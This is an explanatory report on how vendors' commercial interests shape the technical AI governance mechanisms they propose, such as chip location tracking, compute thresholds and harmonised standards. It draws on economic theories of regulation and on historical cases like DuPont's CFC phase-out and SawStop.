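# How Companies' Commercial Interests Shape the Technical AI Rules They Propose

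## What companies propose, and through which channels

Governments that write rules for artificial intelligence (AI) need technical knowledge, such as what a test can detect, how precisely a chip can be located, and what a check would cost. The companies the rules would affect hold much of that knowledge, and they often propose the technical means of enforcement themselves. In June 2026, for example, six companies that track international shipments of sensitive technology wrote to the leaders of the US Congress in support of the Chip Security Act, a bill that would make exporters check where advanced AI chips end up. A law that requires tracking would also bring these companies customers. According to ProPakistani's *US to Location Track AI Chips to Prevent China Exports* (2026), they argued that the checks would close gaps in US export controls and help American chipmakers sell more. Lobbying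 groups for the chipmakers, who would have to carry out the checks, disagreed.

The companies on both sides of that dispute are vendors, meaning companies that sell AI chips, AI models, cloud computing (computing power rented over the internet) or tools for complying with AI rules. An incumbent is a company already established in a market, as opposed to a newcomer or a smaller rival.

### The mechanisms

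A technical governance mechanism is a technical means of enforcing an AI rule or checking compliance with it. Chip location tracking shows whether a chip is still in the country where the exporter was allowed to sell it. Location verification is the broader term for any check on where a chip is, whether by timing signals, inspection or attestation (a formal statement by the company that holds the chip). A compute threshold is the amount of computing power above which a rule applies to a model or chip order. A licence is government permission to do something a rule otherwise forbids, such as exporting a chip to a particular country. Outside testing means that someone independent of the maker examines the chip or model. A content label marks text, an image or a recording as AI-generated, either visibly or through a signal that only software can detect. A technical standard is a written specification,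 agreed in a committee, for building, measuring or testing something.

Actual rules tend to combine several of these. For example, the US policy on selling certain chips to China and Macau combines a licence, a threshold and an outside test. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports, changed this policy in January 2026. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials now consider licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, where they had previously presumed they would refuse. The policy covers only chips with a "total processing performance", the bureau's measure of computing power, below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. An independent laboratory must also test a sample from each shipment in the United States before the chips leave.

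The exact number in a threshold matters to vendors. The Bureau of Industry and Security's now defunct *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, had an exception for small orders that let exporters ship up to 26.9 million units of processing performance a year to one buyer without an individual licence. That is about 1,280 chips at the 2026 ceiling of 21,000 units each. A vendor that persuaded the bureau to double the figure could have sold to more customers without individual licences, while the rule's stated purpose stayed the same.

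### How a US agency makes a rule

Companies that want to influence policy often concentrate on Congress, but Dudley (2021) points out in *Engaging in the Rulemaking Process* that specialist agencies in the executive branch work out most of the detail. Companies can sometimes lobby both on the same subject. Under the U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), the Secretary of Commerce would have a year after enactment to assess which security mechanisms to add to the first set, so a vendor that failed to get its preferred technology into the bill could try again at the department.

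The usual procedure for agencies is notice and comment, which the Administrative Procedure Act lays down. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) gives the sequence, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The agency publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice gives the terms or subject of the rule and the law that authorises it.
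2. The agency keeps a docket, the public file of the rulemaking, which holds the proposal, the supporting material and the comments sent in.
3. Anyone may comment, typically for at least 30 days and mostly through the website Regulations.gov.
4. The agency must review the comments. It may then change the proposal, publish a supplementary one or drop the matter.
5. The agency publishes the final rule with a short statement of its basis and purpose and with its responses to the comments. In most cases the rule takes effect no sooner than 30 days later.

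The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews any rule it considers significant, once before the agency proposes it and again before the agency issues the final version. For the most expensive rules, the agency must also show that the benefits justify the costs. A court can strike down a rule it finds arbitrary, which gives the agency a reason to answer serious objections.

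The Office of the Federal Register's *new submit a formal comment feature* (2014) explains that agencies must consider comments, but they respond to substantive points, often grouped by concern, and don't simply tally who is for and against. One comment with measurements can therefore outweigh a thousand that only state a preference. This is sensible, but it also favours whoever owns the measurements, which for AI chips and models is usually a vendor. Information capture is influence gained by controlling or flooding the technical information that officials rely on.

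For AI chips, though, the notice-and-comment procedure is largely optional. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), a section of the export-control statute, exempts export controls from the notice-and-comment requirement and from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on judicial review. The bureau used that exemption for its January 2026 rule on the H200, which took effect on the day of publication, so there are no public comments to show who asked for a ceiling of 21,000 or for laboratory tests. The bureau did invite comments on the AI Diffusion Rule, but only after the rule took effect on 13 January 2025. The Federal Register entry from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) shows a comment period from 15 January to mid-May and 67 comments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records that the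 bureau told its enforcement staff in May not to apply the rule.

The statute requires the President to notify one committee in each chamber of Congress before amending the export regulations, and to explain why. Companies can therefore talk to those committees as well, and these conversations do not go into a docket.

### Lobbying and what the public learns of it

Direct lobbying means contacting lawmakers or officials on behalf of a company or other client. US law requires lobbyists to register with the Senate and the House. According to *2025 Lobbying Disclosure*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, a hired lobbyist must register for each client that pays, or is likely to pay, more than $3,500 in a quarter. For an organisation with lobbyists on its own staff, the Clerk of the House sets the threshold at $16,000 of lobbying expenses a quarter. Registered lobbyists file quarterly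 reports that name the client and the individual lobbyists and list codes for the general subject. Twice a year they also report certain political contributions.

*Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any large technology company. In the second quarter, the leading AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic spent a record $3.17 million between them. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) found that Anthropic alone spent more that quarter than Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips. The Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) linked the third quarter's rise in spending to bipartisan criticism of the industry and the prospect of more regulation.

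These figures are a poor guide to companies' technical proposals. A quarterly total covers everything a company lobbied on, and lobbyists need not disclose which side they took on a bill or what they told officials about the technology. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, said in November 2026 that Nvidia representatives had told him during technical discussions that the company could carry out the bill's tracking measures. Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Disclosure forms would not have recorded that exchange, though it may have mattered more to the bill than any filing.

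### From EU law to harmonised standard

The European Union leaves more of the technical detail to standards committees. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments amend and adopt them. The AI Act was adopted this way in 2024. It states its requirements in general terms. For example, a high-risk AI system, such as one that sorts job applicants, must reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and people must be able to oversee it. The law mostly doesn't specify how accurate a system must be or how to measure its accuracy.

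The Commission then issues a standardisation request, asking the European standards organisations to fill the gap. Two of them, CEN and CENELEC, accepted such a request for AI and assigned the work to their Joint Technical Committee 21. The committee writes its own standards and adopts international ones, including some still being developed by the AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC, the two main worldwide standards bodies. After national standards bodies approve a text, the Commission can publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

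At that point the text has legal weight as a harmonised standard, a European technical standard that the Commission requested and that companies can follow to show they meet an EU law. A product built to it gets a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Companies can ignore the standard, but they must then prove compliance by their own means, which most prefer to avoid.

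A vendor can therefore try to influence the text of the law, the Commission's request, the European committee's work or, earlier, the drafts of the international subcommittee, which the European committee may adopt. Setting standards attracts far less notice than making the law, but it can matter as much to a vendor, because a standard settles what "robust" means in practice and companies' own employees can sit on the committees that write it.

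### Where a vendor stands towards a rule

What a vendor can gain from a proposal depends on which of four positions it holds in relation to the rule. The simplest is that of the regulated party, which must comply with the rule. Under the Chip Security Act, this would include Nvidia and the other exporters of advanced chips. ITI (2025), a trade association of technology companies, opposed the bill in a letter warning that Chinese chipmakers could market their own products as "tracking-free". It asked Congress to support a study of location verification instead.

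A compliance supplier is a company that would sell the product or service a proposed rule requires others to use. GeoComply, which sells location checks to regulated industries, is one example. In *The Chip Security Act* (2026), GeoComply and the American Security Fund, a non-profit advocacy group, urged Congress to pass the bill and make location verification a core part of US export policy. GeoComply's page *Location verification for export controls* offers chip exporters this kind of check and invites them to book a demonstration. The company is open about the connection, and the page links to the policy report.

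Independence rules remove only part of a supplier's commercial interest. The January 2026 export rule bars the laboratories that test chips from having a financial interest in any party to the sale. That takes away a reason to pass a bad shipment, but a laboratory still earns fees because the test is compulsory, and would earn more if the bureau extended the test to other chips.

A third group of companies buys from the regulated ones. Compliance may raise the prices these customers pay, but some rules favour them. The same January 2026 rule requires exporters to certify that sales to China will not delay any order from American customers, and it caps shipments to China and Macau at half the number of units shipped for use in the United States. The bureau justifies these conditions on national-security grounds, but they also give American cloud companies and AI developers priority for the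 chips.

The remaining position is that of the regulated party's rival, which gains when a rule burdens its competitor. A company can even gain from a rule that it must obey itself, provided the rule hurts its rivals more. Economists call backing a rule for this reason "raising rivals' costs." Export controls are a more complicated case because they restrict the foreign buyer as well as the seller. A limit on chip sales to China costs Nvidia revenue, but it may slow the Chinese developers that compete with OpenAI and Anthropic.

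One company can have several interests in the same rule. Google designs AI chips, buys Nvidia's, rents out computing power and trains its own models. The AI Diffusion Rule controlled exports of chips and of the weights of powerful models (the numbers that make up a trained model), and it set conditions on renting computing power to foreign customers for training such models. The rule therefore affected Google as a regulated company and as both a customer and a rival of Nvidia. Outsiders can't easily tell where its overall interest lay, and different parts of the company may well have disagreed about it.

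### Three effects, and the question of motive

A proposal can serve safety, protect incumbents, sell a product, or do all three. Location verification, for example, could make smuggling harder, which is a real problem: in March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of AI servers to China. It would also bring business to companies like GeoComply.

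Its effect on incumbents is less clear. In a letter published by Senator Cotton's office (2026), two lead sponsors of the bill said that better checks would let American companies "open new markets". ITI instead expects them to lose sales to Chinese chipmakers. Among American firms, a tracking system with a large fixed cost would presumably hurt the smallest chipmaker most, though that depends on how the Commerce Department wrote the requirement and whether cheap off-the-shelf services were available.

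Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes industry participation as both an important part of policymaking and a possible cause of capture. Capture is an outcome, so evidence that a company lobbied for a rule or profited from it does not establish capture without some evidence that the public lost.

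A company's motives for making a proposal don't determine what the proposal would do. GeoComply would profit from compulsory location checks, but its central technical argument still holds. A server sends a signal to the chip and times the reply, and since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot speed it up. Engineers would need to test whether the method works well enough across real networks. Conversely, a chipmaker might sincerely believe that tracking would make its products less secure, and its opposition could still leave a smuggling route open.

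Questions about motive and effects also need different evidence. A company's private statements, and how it acts when its interests change, are evidence of its motive. Evidence of a rule's effects comes from technical tests by people with no stake in the result, and from seeing who gains and who loses once the rule is in force. An official choosing between proposals mostly needs to know their effects. Motive matters when the official cannot test a claim and has to rely on the company's word, as Foster did when Nvidia's representatives said the tracking could be done.

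## What economic theory predicts

If companies back only rules that raise their profits, economists can work out which rules companies are likely to back and how much officials can learn from the companies' advice. Much of this theory dates from 1971 to 1986, and its examples come from industries such as oil, trucking and petrochemicals. The theory can't establish why a particular company made a particular proposal, but officials can compare the proposal with what the theory predicts.

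### Why companies ask for regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit, contrary to the common view that governments impose it to protect the public. He assumed that companies want profit, that politicians want to win elections, and that voters learn about a policy only when it affects them enough to be worth the effort. A rule that gives one industry a large gain and costs each voter a few dollars therefore has organised supporters and hardly any opponents. The industry offers a political party votes and resources, such as campaign contributions, and gets the rule in return.

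Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to seek control over who may enter its market. A cash subsidy would be less useful because it attracts newcomers who then share it. Industries also seek help with fixing prices, and measures that hold back substitutes or promote products people buy alongside their own. Butter producers, for instance, would like the government to suppress margarine and encourage bread.

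Some of Stigler's evidence concerns technical rules. In the early 1930s every US state limited the size and weight of trucks, which competed with railways on short journeys. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across 48 states, the limits on four-wheel trucks were looser where farms had more trucks, where the average rail journey was longer and where the roads were better. Together, these factors accounted for about half of the variation in these limits. Road damage was a public concern, so the limits seem to have reflected the interests of both the public and the railways.

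The theory predicts that established AI vendors will prefer entry requirements to grants. One such requirement is a licence to train powerful models, which some developers have proposed. The theory also predicts that chipmakers will favour public money for data centres, which need their chips, and that companies selling access to their models will favour limits on rival models that anyone can download for free. Stigler expected an industry to have less success in winning favourable rules when the people who would pay for them are few and organised. A handful of large cloud companies would resist a rule that raised the price of AI chips, but a rule that added a few cents to millions of subscriptions might meet no resistance.

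Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although readers now identify it with the idea. Its central claim is also too strong, and an essay on ProMarket, a website about economics and politics, lists that claim first among the article's core weaknesses. The economist Sam Peltzman's more moderate version, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), is that a rule can do good on balance and still favour large companies. For example, drug companies must prove to US regulators that a new medicine is safe and effective, and large companies can afford this far more easily than small ones.

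Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies Stigler's reasoning to AI and expects the largest technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them. Dickinson gives this as a reason to rely on general law instead of new AI statutes. This prediction depends on Stigler's theory, though, and his own evidence for a general rule is modest. Stigler tried to explain when states began licensing various occupations, but called his results "not robust".

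### Moral allies

Bruce Yandle reviewed proposed US regulations as a government economist in the 1970s. He had expected companies to oppose expensive rules but found that some were afraid of losing them. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he explained this using the example of laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support such laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because the bars are their competitors. The Baptists' moral argument gives the law a public justification that the bootleggers could not offer.

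Yandle assumed that regulators also look after their own interests. They want to avoid mistakes, keep enforcement cheap and stay on good terms with legislators, so they tend to choose simple, uniform rules. One such rule required petrochemical plants to cut emissions by the same percentage at every stack, although a single target for the whole plant would have achieved the same reduction at much lower cost.

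Economic theory predicts that a vendor with an interest in a rule will look for one that serves a cause many people already support and that officials can administer easily. GeoComply's joint call with the American Security Fund for chip location checks fits this pattern. A rule that fits the pattern may still be good, since the moral argument for it may be correct. The theory mainly helps with the design of the rule. If the concern is smuggling, an official can ask whether another way of checking chips would reduce it equally well while bringing the supplier less business.

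The theory also predicts when companies will change sides. Yandle observed that a technology protected by regulation can become obsolete and leave the protected company stuck with the old rules, as happened to the telephone monopoly AT&T. A vendor that backs a rule for commercial reasons should lose interest once the rule is no longer profitable, while one that backs it out of conviction should not. Sixteen years later, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called the theory "crude", and it is more a way of classifying cases than a quantitative model.

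### Raising rivals' costs, with numbers

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) analyzes when a dominant company profits from raising its competitors' production costs. It models a market in which one large company sets the price and many small rivals accept it. Raising rivals' costs can be profitable immediately, whereas cutting prices to drive them out loses money at first and may never pay off. A mandatory product standard is one way to raise those costs, because it may exclude rivals while costing the large company almost nothing.

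The simplest case is a fixed cost. Suppose a rule requires every chipmaker to run a tracking system that costs $20 million a year, however many chips it sells. A large maker that sells 1,000,000 chips a year pays $20 a chip, while a small maker that sells 20,000 pays $1,000. If chips sell for about $10,000, the rule costs the large maker 0.2% of its revenue and the small maker 10%.

Suppose the rule instead requires an outside company to check every chip, for $100 each. The large maker pays $100 million and the small one $2 million, but both pay $100 a chip. The large maker loses its advantage of $980 a chip, and its total cost is five times what it was under the tracking system. If both makers care only about profit, the large one should therefore argue for the tracking system and the small one for the outside checks. Exempting makers that sell fewer than 100,000 chips from the tracking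 rule would give the small maker the advantage, because it would pay nothing while the large one still paid $20 a chip.

The large maker doesn't immediately gain the $980 as profit, because a fixed bill doesn't change what it costs the small maker to produce one more chip, so the small maker has no reason to produce fewer. In Salop and Scheffman's analysis, a fixed cost helps the large company when some rivals close because they can't cover the bill, or when newcomers decide not to enter. A cost on each chip helps the large company sooner, because small rivals cut output and the market price rises.

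The large company gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost does. With its output and demand for the product unchanged, the condition is:

ΔMC > ΔAC × (1 + ε ÷ ((1 − σ) × εₛ))

Here ΔMC is the rise in the rivals' cost of producing one more unit, ΔAC is the rise in the large company's average cost, and σ is its market share. When the price rises by 1%, total demand falls by ε percent and the rivals' output rises by εₛ percent.

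Suppose the large chipmaker has 80% of the market, and each 1% rise in price cuts demand by 0.5% and raises the rivals' output by 2%. The bracket then equals 2.25, so the large maker gains only if the rule costs the rivals more than 2.25 times what it costs the large maker. Suppose also that the rule allows either method of checking. The large maker builds its own system for $20 a chip, and the rivals hire the outside company for $100 a chip. The market price rises by about $44, so the large maker earns about $24 more on each chip. If the rule made everyone pay the $100 fee, the large maker would earn about $56 less on each chip.

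The model predicts that an incumbent will propose requirements that it already meets or can meet cheaply at scale, and will oppose per-unit charges. A patent holder can also seek a mandate for its own technology. Markets that are hard to enter are an exception. Salop and Scheffman found that if buyers in such markets have few alternatives, even a rule that raises every company's costs equally can raise the industry's profits.

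A rule that raises prices can still be good for the public. If the rule makes a product more attractive to buyers, they can be better off even at the higher price. A requirement to track chips would mostly benefit people who never buy them. An official would have to add those benefits separately, because the model includes only effects on companies and their customers.

### When a rule covers only the uses of a model

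One company often builds a general-purpose AI model and another adapts it for a particular job, such as medical screening. The adapting company is a downstream developer. A rule can therefore shift work between business partners as well as between rivals. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled this as a game with a regulator, a model maker and a specialist that adapts the model. The game has four steps:

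1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level, or floor, for the model maker, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies agree on how to share the revenue.
3. The model maker invests in safety and passes the model on.
4. The specialist makes the model safer still, or leaves it as it is.

Either company can walk away, in which case neither earns anything. In the simplest version, revenue rises in proportion to the product's final safety, so buyers pay for safety. Each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds, so adding twice as much costs four times as much. The table shows the results when costs and revenue are scaled to 1, as in the paper's worked examples, and the companies split the revenue equally.

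| Floor | Final safety | Model maker's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 for the specialist only | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.60 for the specialist only | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the model maker, 1.00 for the specialist | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, each company adds 0.25 to the product's safety. The model maker invests because a less safe product would earn less, and the specialist would not add more than 0.25 to make up the difference. If a rule requires the specialist to reach 0.40, the model maker can add nothing and leave the specialist to meet the requirement alone. Revenue falls a little, but the model maker saves its entire cost and ends up slightly better off. The specialist loses most of its profit, and the product's safety falls from 0.50 to 0.40.

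This happens only when the floor is weak, meaning lower than the safety level the companies would reach without regulation. With these numbers, floors between 0.375 and 0.50 reduce safety, and lower ones change nothing. A floor of 0.60 on the specialist raises safety, but the model maker contributes almost nothing and keeps all the profit. Laufer and colleagues proved that, with costs of this shape, some weak downstream floor reduces safety whenever both companies get a share of the revenue. The range of harmful floors is wider when the model maker takes the larger share.

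Floors on both companies work better because they solve a problem of trust. Both would earn more if each invested more, but once the model maker has done so, the specialist does best by cutting back. A floor on each commits both to the higher investment. In the last row, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they would without a rule. A company that asks to be regulated may therefore be acting in both its own interest and the public's, which Laufer and colleagues suggest could partly explain why some companies openly call for rules.

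In this economic model, a model maker that asks governments to regulate only the uses of AI would often profit from such rules at its customers' expense. Whether the rules would also reduce safety depends on how high the safety floor is, so an official would need to know how safe products already are. There can be good reasons to regulate uses, because some dangers, such as bad medical advice, arise only in certain applications, and rules for model makers alone would leave a reckless specialist free to cause them.

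The weakest part of the argument is probably the assumption that buyers pay extra for safety. If they didn't, neither company would invest in safety without a rule, so no floor could make matters worse. The model also treats safety as a single number that each company adds to, and it assumes that the regulator can measure safety and enforce a minimum. Laufer and colleagues relaxed one simplification by simulating 49,686 games in which the companies invested in performance as well as safety. Weak downstream floors still backfired in some of these games, and floors on both companies could still leave both better off.

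### How much an interested adviser can convey

Officials usually have to ask companies for the facts that would settle such questions, such as how safe current products are. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses advice from an expert who knows more than the decision-maker and wants a somewhat different decision. The expert can say anything without penalty, and the decision-maker cannot check it but knows which way the expert leans. The paper shows that the expert can credibly convey only a rough range, never the exact value. The closer the two sides' interests, the more the advice can convey. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in the proof and confirmed the theorem.

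Suppose the scale of chip smuggling lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and an official wants the strictness of a rule to match it. A compliance supplier knows the true scale but wants the rule to be 0.1 stricter than the official does. If the official believed the supplier's exact figures, the supplier would overstate the scale by 0.1. The official would soon learn to subtract 0.1, and the supplier would then exaggerate more, so the official could not rely on exact figures.

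The supplier can credibly make only two statements, "low" for a scale below 0.3 and "high" for a scale above it. The official sets strictness at the middle of the stated range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". If the true scale is 0.2, the supplier wants a strictness of 0.3. That is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so the supplier does best by truthfully saying "low". If the supplier wanted strictness to be 0.25 or more above the true scale, none of its statements would be credible. If it wanted only 0.01 more, it could credibly distinguish seven levels.

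"Low", which goes against the supplier's interest, is more informative than "high" because it leaves a range of 0.3 instead of 0.7. Advice against the adviser's own interest therefore deserves more weight. If Nvidia's representatives did tell Congressman Foster that the company could carry out chip tracking, that is better evidence than its trade group's doubts, because Nvidia would gain from lawmakers believing that tracking is impractical.

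Officials can learn more when companies supply evidence they can check. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) assumes that companies can withhold such evidence but cannot fake it. A sceptical official can then learn a great deal from silence. Suppose a chipmaker has tested a tracking method that might locate chips to within 10, 100 or 1,000 kilometres, and wants the official to think the method is precise. If the official takes silence to mean the worst result, a chipmaker that got 100 kilometres will publish so that the official doesn't assume 1,000. Only a chipmaker that got 1,000 will stay silent, and the official can guess its result. If the official instead takes silence to mean an average result, a chipmaker that got 1,000 kilometres can mislead the official by staying silent.

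This reasoning works only if the official knows that the chipmaker ran the test and what it wants the official to believe. Milgrom and Roberts found that a well-informed and sophisticated decision-maker may not need competing advisers, but that competition is generally not enough to protect a poorly informed or naive one. Competition does help such a decision-maker when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because one side will publish what the other hides. Chipmakers and location-checking companies come close to meeting this condition on chip tracking. Large AI developers might not if, for example, they all gained from putting the burden on downstream developers. Each could then withhold the same unfavourable test results, and even a large number of comments from them would not reveal those results.

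*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating*, a later paper on the same kind of problem, shows that adding an interested party can leave the decision-maker worse off when evidence is costly to disclose. Each party may disclose less because it expects the others to disclose. A vendor should therefore be expected to publish favourable measurements and withhold the rest, which it can do without lying.

### What would prove capture

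Companies ask for rules that suit them, whether those rules would harm or help the public. In Laufer and colleagues' game-theoretic model, minimum safety standards for both companies raise profits by a third and double safety. An industry's support for a rule is therefore weak evidence of regulatory capture.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter sets a stricter standard of proof. Anyone who alleges capture must show that the industry intended to turn the rule to its own benefit, that it took steps that could plausibly have achieved this, and that the rule departs from the public interest.

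GeoComply's support for location checks shows how demanding this standard is. The company would profit from the checks and has openly urged Congress to act. Those facts are relevant to intent and action, but someone would still have to show that the checks would serve the public badly, perhaps because they would catch few smugglers or because a cheaper method would work equally well. Even intent and action would be hard to show for the January 2026 chip export rule, which has no public comments. The standard also applies to companies that block or weaken a rule, and Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and a small compliance supplier should all face the same three requirements.

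The hardest requirement to prove is usually that the rule departs from the public interest. Proving this takes an estimate, from outside the industry, of what a good rule would look like, and officials lack one when vendors hold most of the data. Private meetings also leave little evidence of intent or action. A standard this strict will therefore miss some real cases of capture, and a failure to prove capture does not show that a rule serves the public.

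## What happened in earlier industries

Most AI rules are too new for anyone to know who gained or lost from them. The chemical, power tool and memory chip industries have older cases in which a company stood to gain from a technical rule and the result is now clear.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and solvents, destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that shields people from ultraviolet radiation. The American company DuPont, the world's dominant CFC producer, promised in 1975 to stop making them if their use threatened health, but for years it argued that the evidence didn't justify deep cuts.

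DuPont changed its position on CFCs in stages. It backed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that limited them. But on 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to US senators that the science "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions" (quoted in *Du Pont*, Greenpeace's hostile history of the company). Later that month DuPont announced that it would phase out CFC production. A teaching case from the business school INSEAD (2026) describes this as the end of nearly two decades of wavering.

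Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, attribute DuPont's shift to supporting international limits on CFCs to profit, the political effect of the discovery of the ozone hole, and the threat of US regulation. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and international limits would create a market for substitutes that only DuPont and a few other producers could supply. On this reading, DuPont was raising its rivals' costs by supporting the limits.

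DuPont's patent record only partly supports this. *DuPont Scientist Works to Develop Safer Refrigerants* reports that company researchers had filed 20 patents on a family of substitutes called HFCs by the end of 1989, and that DuPont began selling its first HFC blends in 1991. Both dates are after DuPont changed its position. In 1986 nobody had a commercial process for making HFC-134a, which later replaced CFCs in car air conditioners, so DuPont was counting on products it could not yet sell.

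Under the threat of US rules, DuPont also had a defensive commercial reason to prefer a treaty to a national law. A law that applied only in the United States would have cut its sales but left foreign producers unrestricted.

Neither motive explains the timing well. If the prospect of selling substitutes had been enough, Heckert would hardly have argued against deep cuts six months after governments signed the treaty. DuPont's patents and factories cannot have changed much between his letter and the announcement, but the scientific evidence did. On 15 March a panel led by NASA reported that ozone was thinning over the northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica. The new evidence probably determined when DuPont acted, and the substitutes made acting affordable.

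Whatever the motive, the public benefit was large. The Montreal Protocol has halted 99% of the world's production of ozone-depleting substances, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018). DuPont benefited again when regulators began to restrict HFCs, which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate, because it had another generation of products ready. In *DuPont Fluorochemicals Continues Leadership to Address Climate Change*, a company release on Thomasnet, a DuPont director says these products would help customers comply with the new rules.

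### Forecasts of what a rule will cost

Companies that oppose a rule often argue that it will cost too much, and such forecasts can be wrong. An influential 1986 estimate of the cost of phasing out CFCs was too high, partly because the forecasters did not expect the substitute HFC-134a to be available. By the early 1990s, most new American cars used HFC-134a in their air conditioners.

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) checked whether this was typical. In *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, they compared the predicted costs of 28 rules, mostly on pollution and workplace safety, with later assessments of their actual costs. The forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 rules and too low for only 3. Their earlier working paper, which covers 25 rules, gives a fuller breakdown and counts a forecast as accurate if the later figure was within 25% of it or within the forecast's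 own margin of error.

| What the agency forecast | Too high | Too low | Accurate | Could not tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 12 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Cost per unit of pollution removed | 12 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| Amount of pollution removed | 9 | 4 | 10 | 2 |

Total costs were often lower than expected because the rule achieved less than expected. For example, plants spent far less than predicted on a 1976 rule to protect coke-oven workers, largely because many did not fully comply. In such cases, the public also received less of the benefit. For rules from the two main US agencies in the sample, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, forecasts of the cost per unit were too low about as often as they were too high. The clearest overestimates involved rules that let companies choose how to comply, such as tradable pollution permits.

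The agencies made these forecasts, but companies influenced them because regulated industries supplied most of the data. Harrington and colleagues also point to a bias in how agencies correct mistakes. If a forecast is too low, the affected companies complain and the agency raises it, but hardly anyone complains about a forecast that is too high.

There is less evidence on the companies' own forecasts. Harrington and colleagues cite a 1980 consultancy study in which the EPA's forecasts of capital spending ranged from 26% below the reported figure to 156% above it. The industry's overestimates were somewhat larger than the agency's. Before the United States introduced tradable permits for sulphur dioxide in 1990, industry estimated the cost at up to $1,500 a ton. Permits later traded at about $150, partly because railway deregulation had made low-sulphur coal cheaper to ship.

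Industry groups dispute the overall pattern. *EPA Critiques Its Estimated Rulemaking Cost Calculations* (2012), from AGC, an association of building contractors, asserts that the EPA consistently underestimates costs, based on AGC members' experience rather than a comparison of forecasts with results. Morgenstern's *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (2017) made 34 newer comparisons and found only a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits.

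Counting how many forecasts were too high or too low also doesn't prove bias. Suppose that out of ten rules, nine cost $100 million each and one costs $600 million. An agency that can't tell in advance which rule is the expensive one would do best to forecast the average, $150 million, for every rule. Its forecasts would be too high for nine of the ten rules, but their total would be correct.

These studies justify some scepticism when a regulated company says a rule would be ruinous, particularly if the rule allows cheaper ways to comply, but they don't justify cutting every cost forecast by a fixed percentage. They also provide little evidence about compliance suppliers, who instead gain if officials expect a low cost.

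### SawStop's patented safety device

Officials had forecasts from both sides when they considered a safety rule for table saws. Stephen Gass, a patent attorney with a doctorate in physics, invented a device that detects when a finger touches the spinning blade and stops it almost at once. Robert Adler, who sat on the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) and supported the rule, recalls in *Statement of Commissioner Robert S. Adler* that Gass tried for several years to license the device to saw manufacturers and failed. In April 2003 Gass and his partners petitioned the commission to require this kind of protection on table saws, and in 2004 their company, SawStop, began selling its own saws.

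The commission proposed a rule in 2017 and a revised version in 2023. The revised version would have required a saw to cut no deeper than 3.5 millimetres into a test probe, used in place of a finger, when the probe moved towards the blade at one metre a second. Manufacturers could have met that limit by any method.

CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) estimated that about 49,200 people a year needed medical treatment after touching a table saw blade. Emergency departments alone treated about 2,800 amputations in 2017. Manufacturers had been fitting better blade guards under a voluntary standard since 2010, but the number of injuries did not fall between 2010 and 2021. In about 89% of the 2017 injuries, the guard was not in use.

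The device also worked when the commission's staff, who had nothing to sell, tested it. They pushed probes into the blades of a SawStop saw and a Bosch saw with a rival system, and no cut was deeper than 2.8 millimetres.

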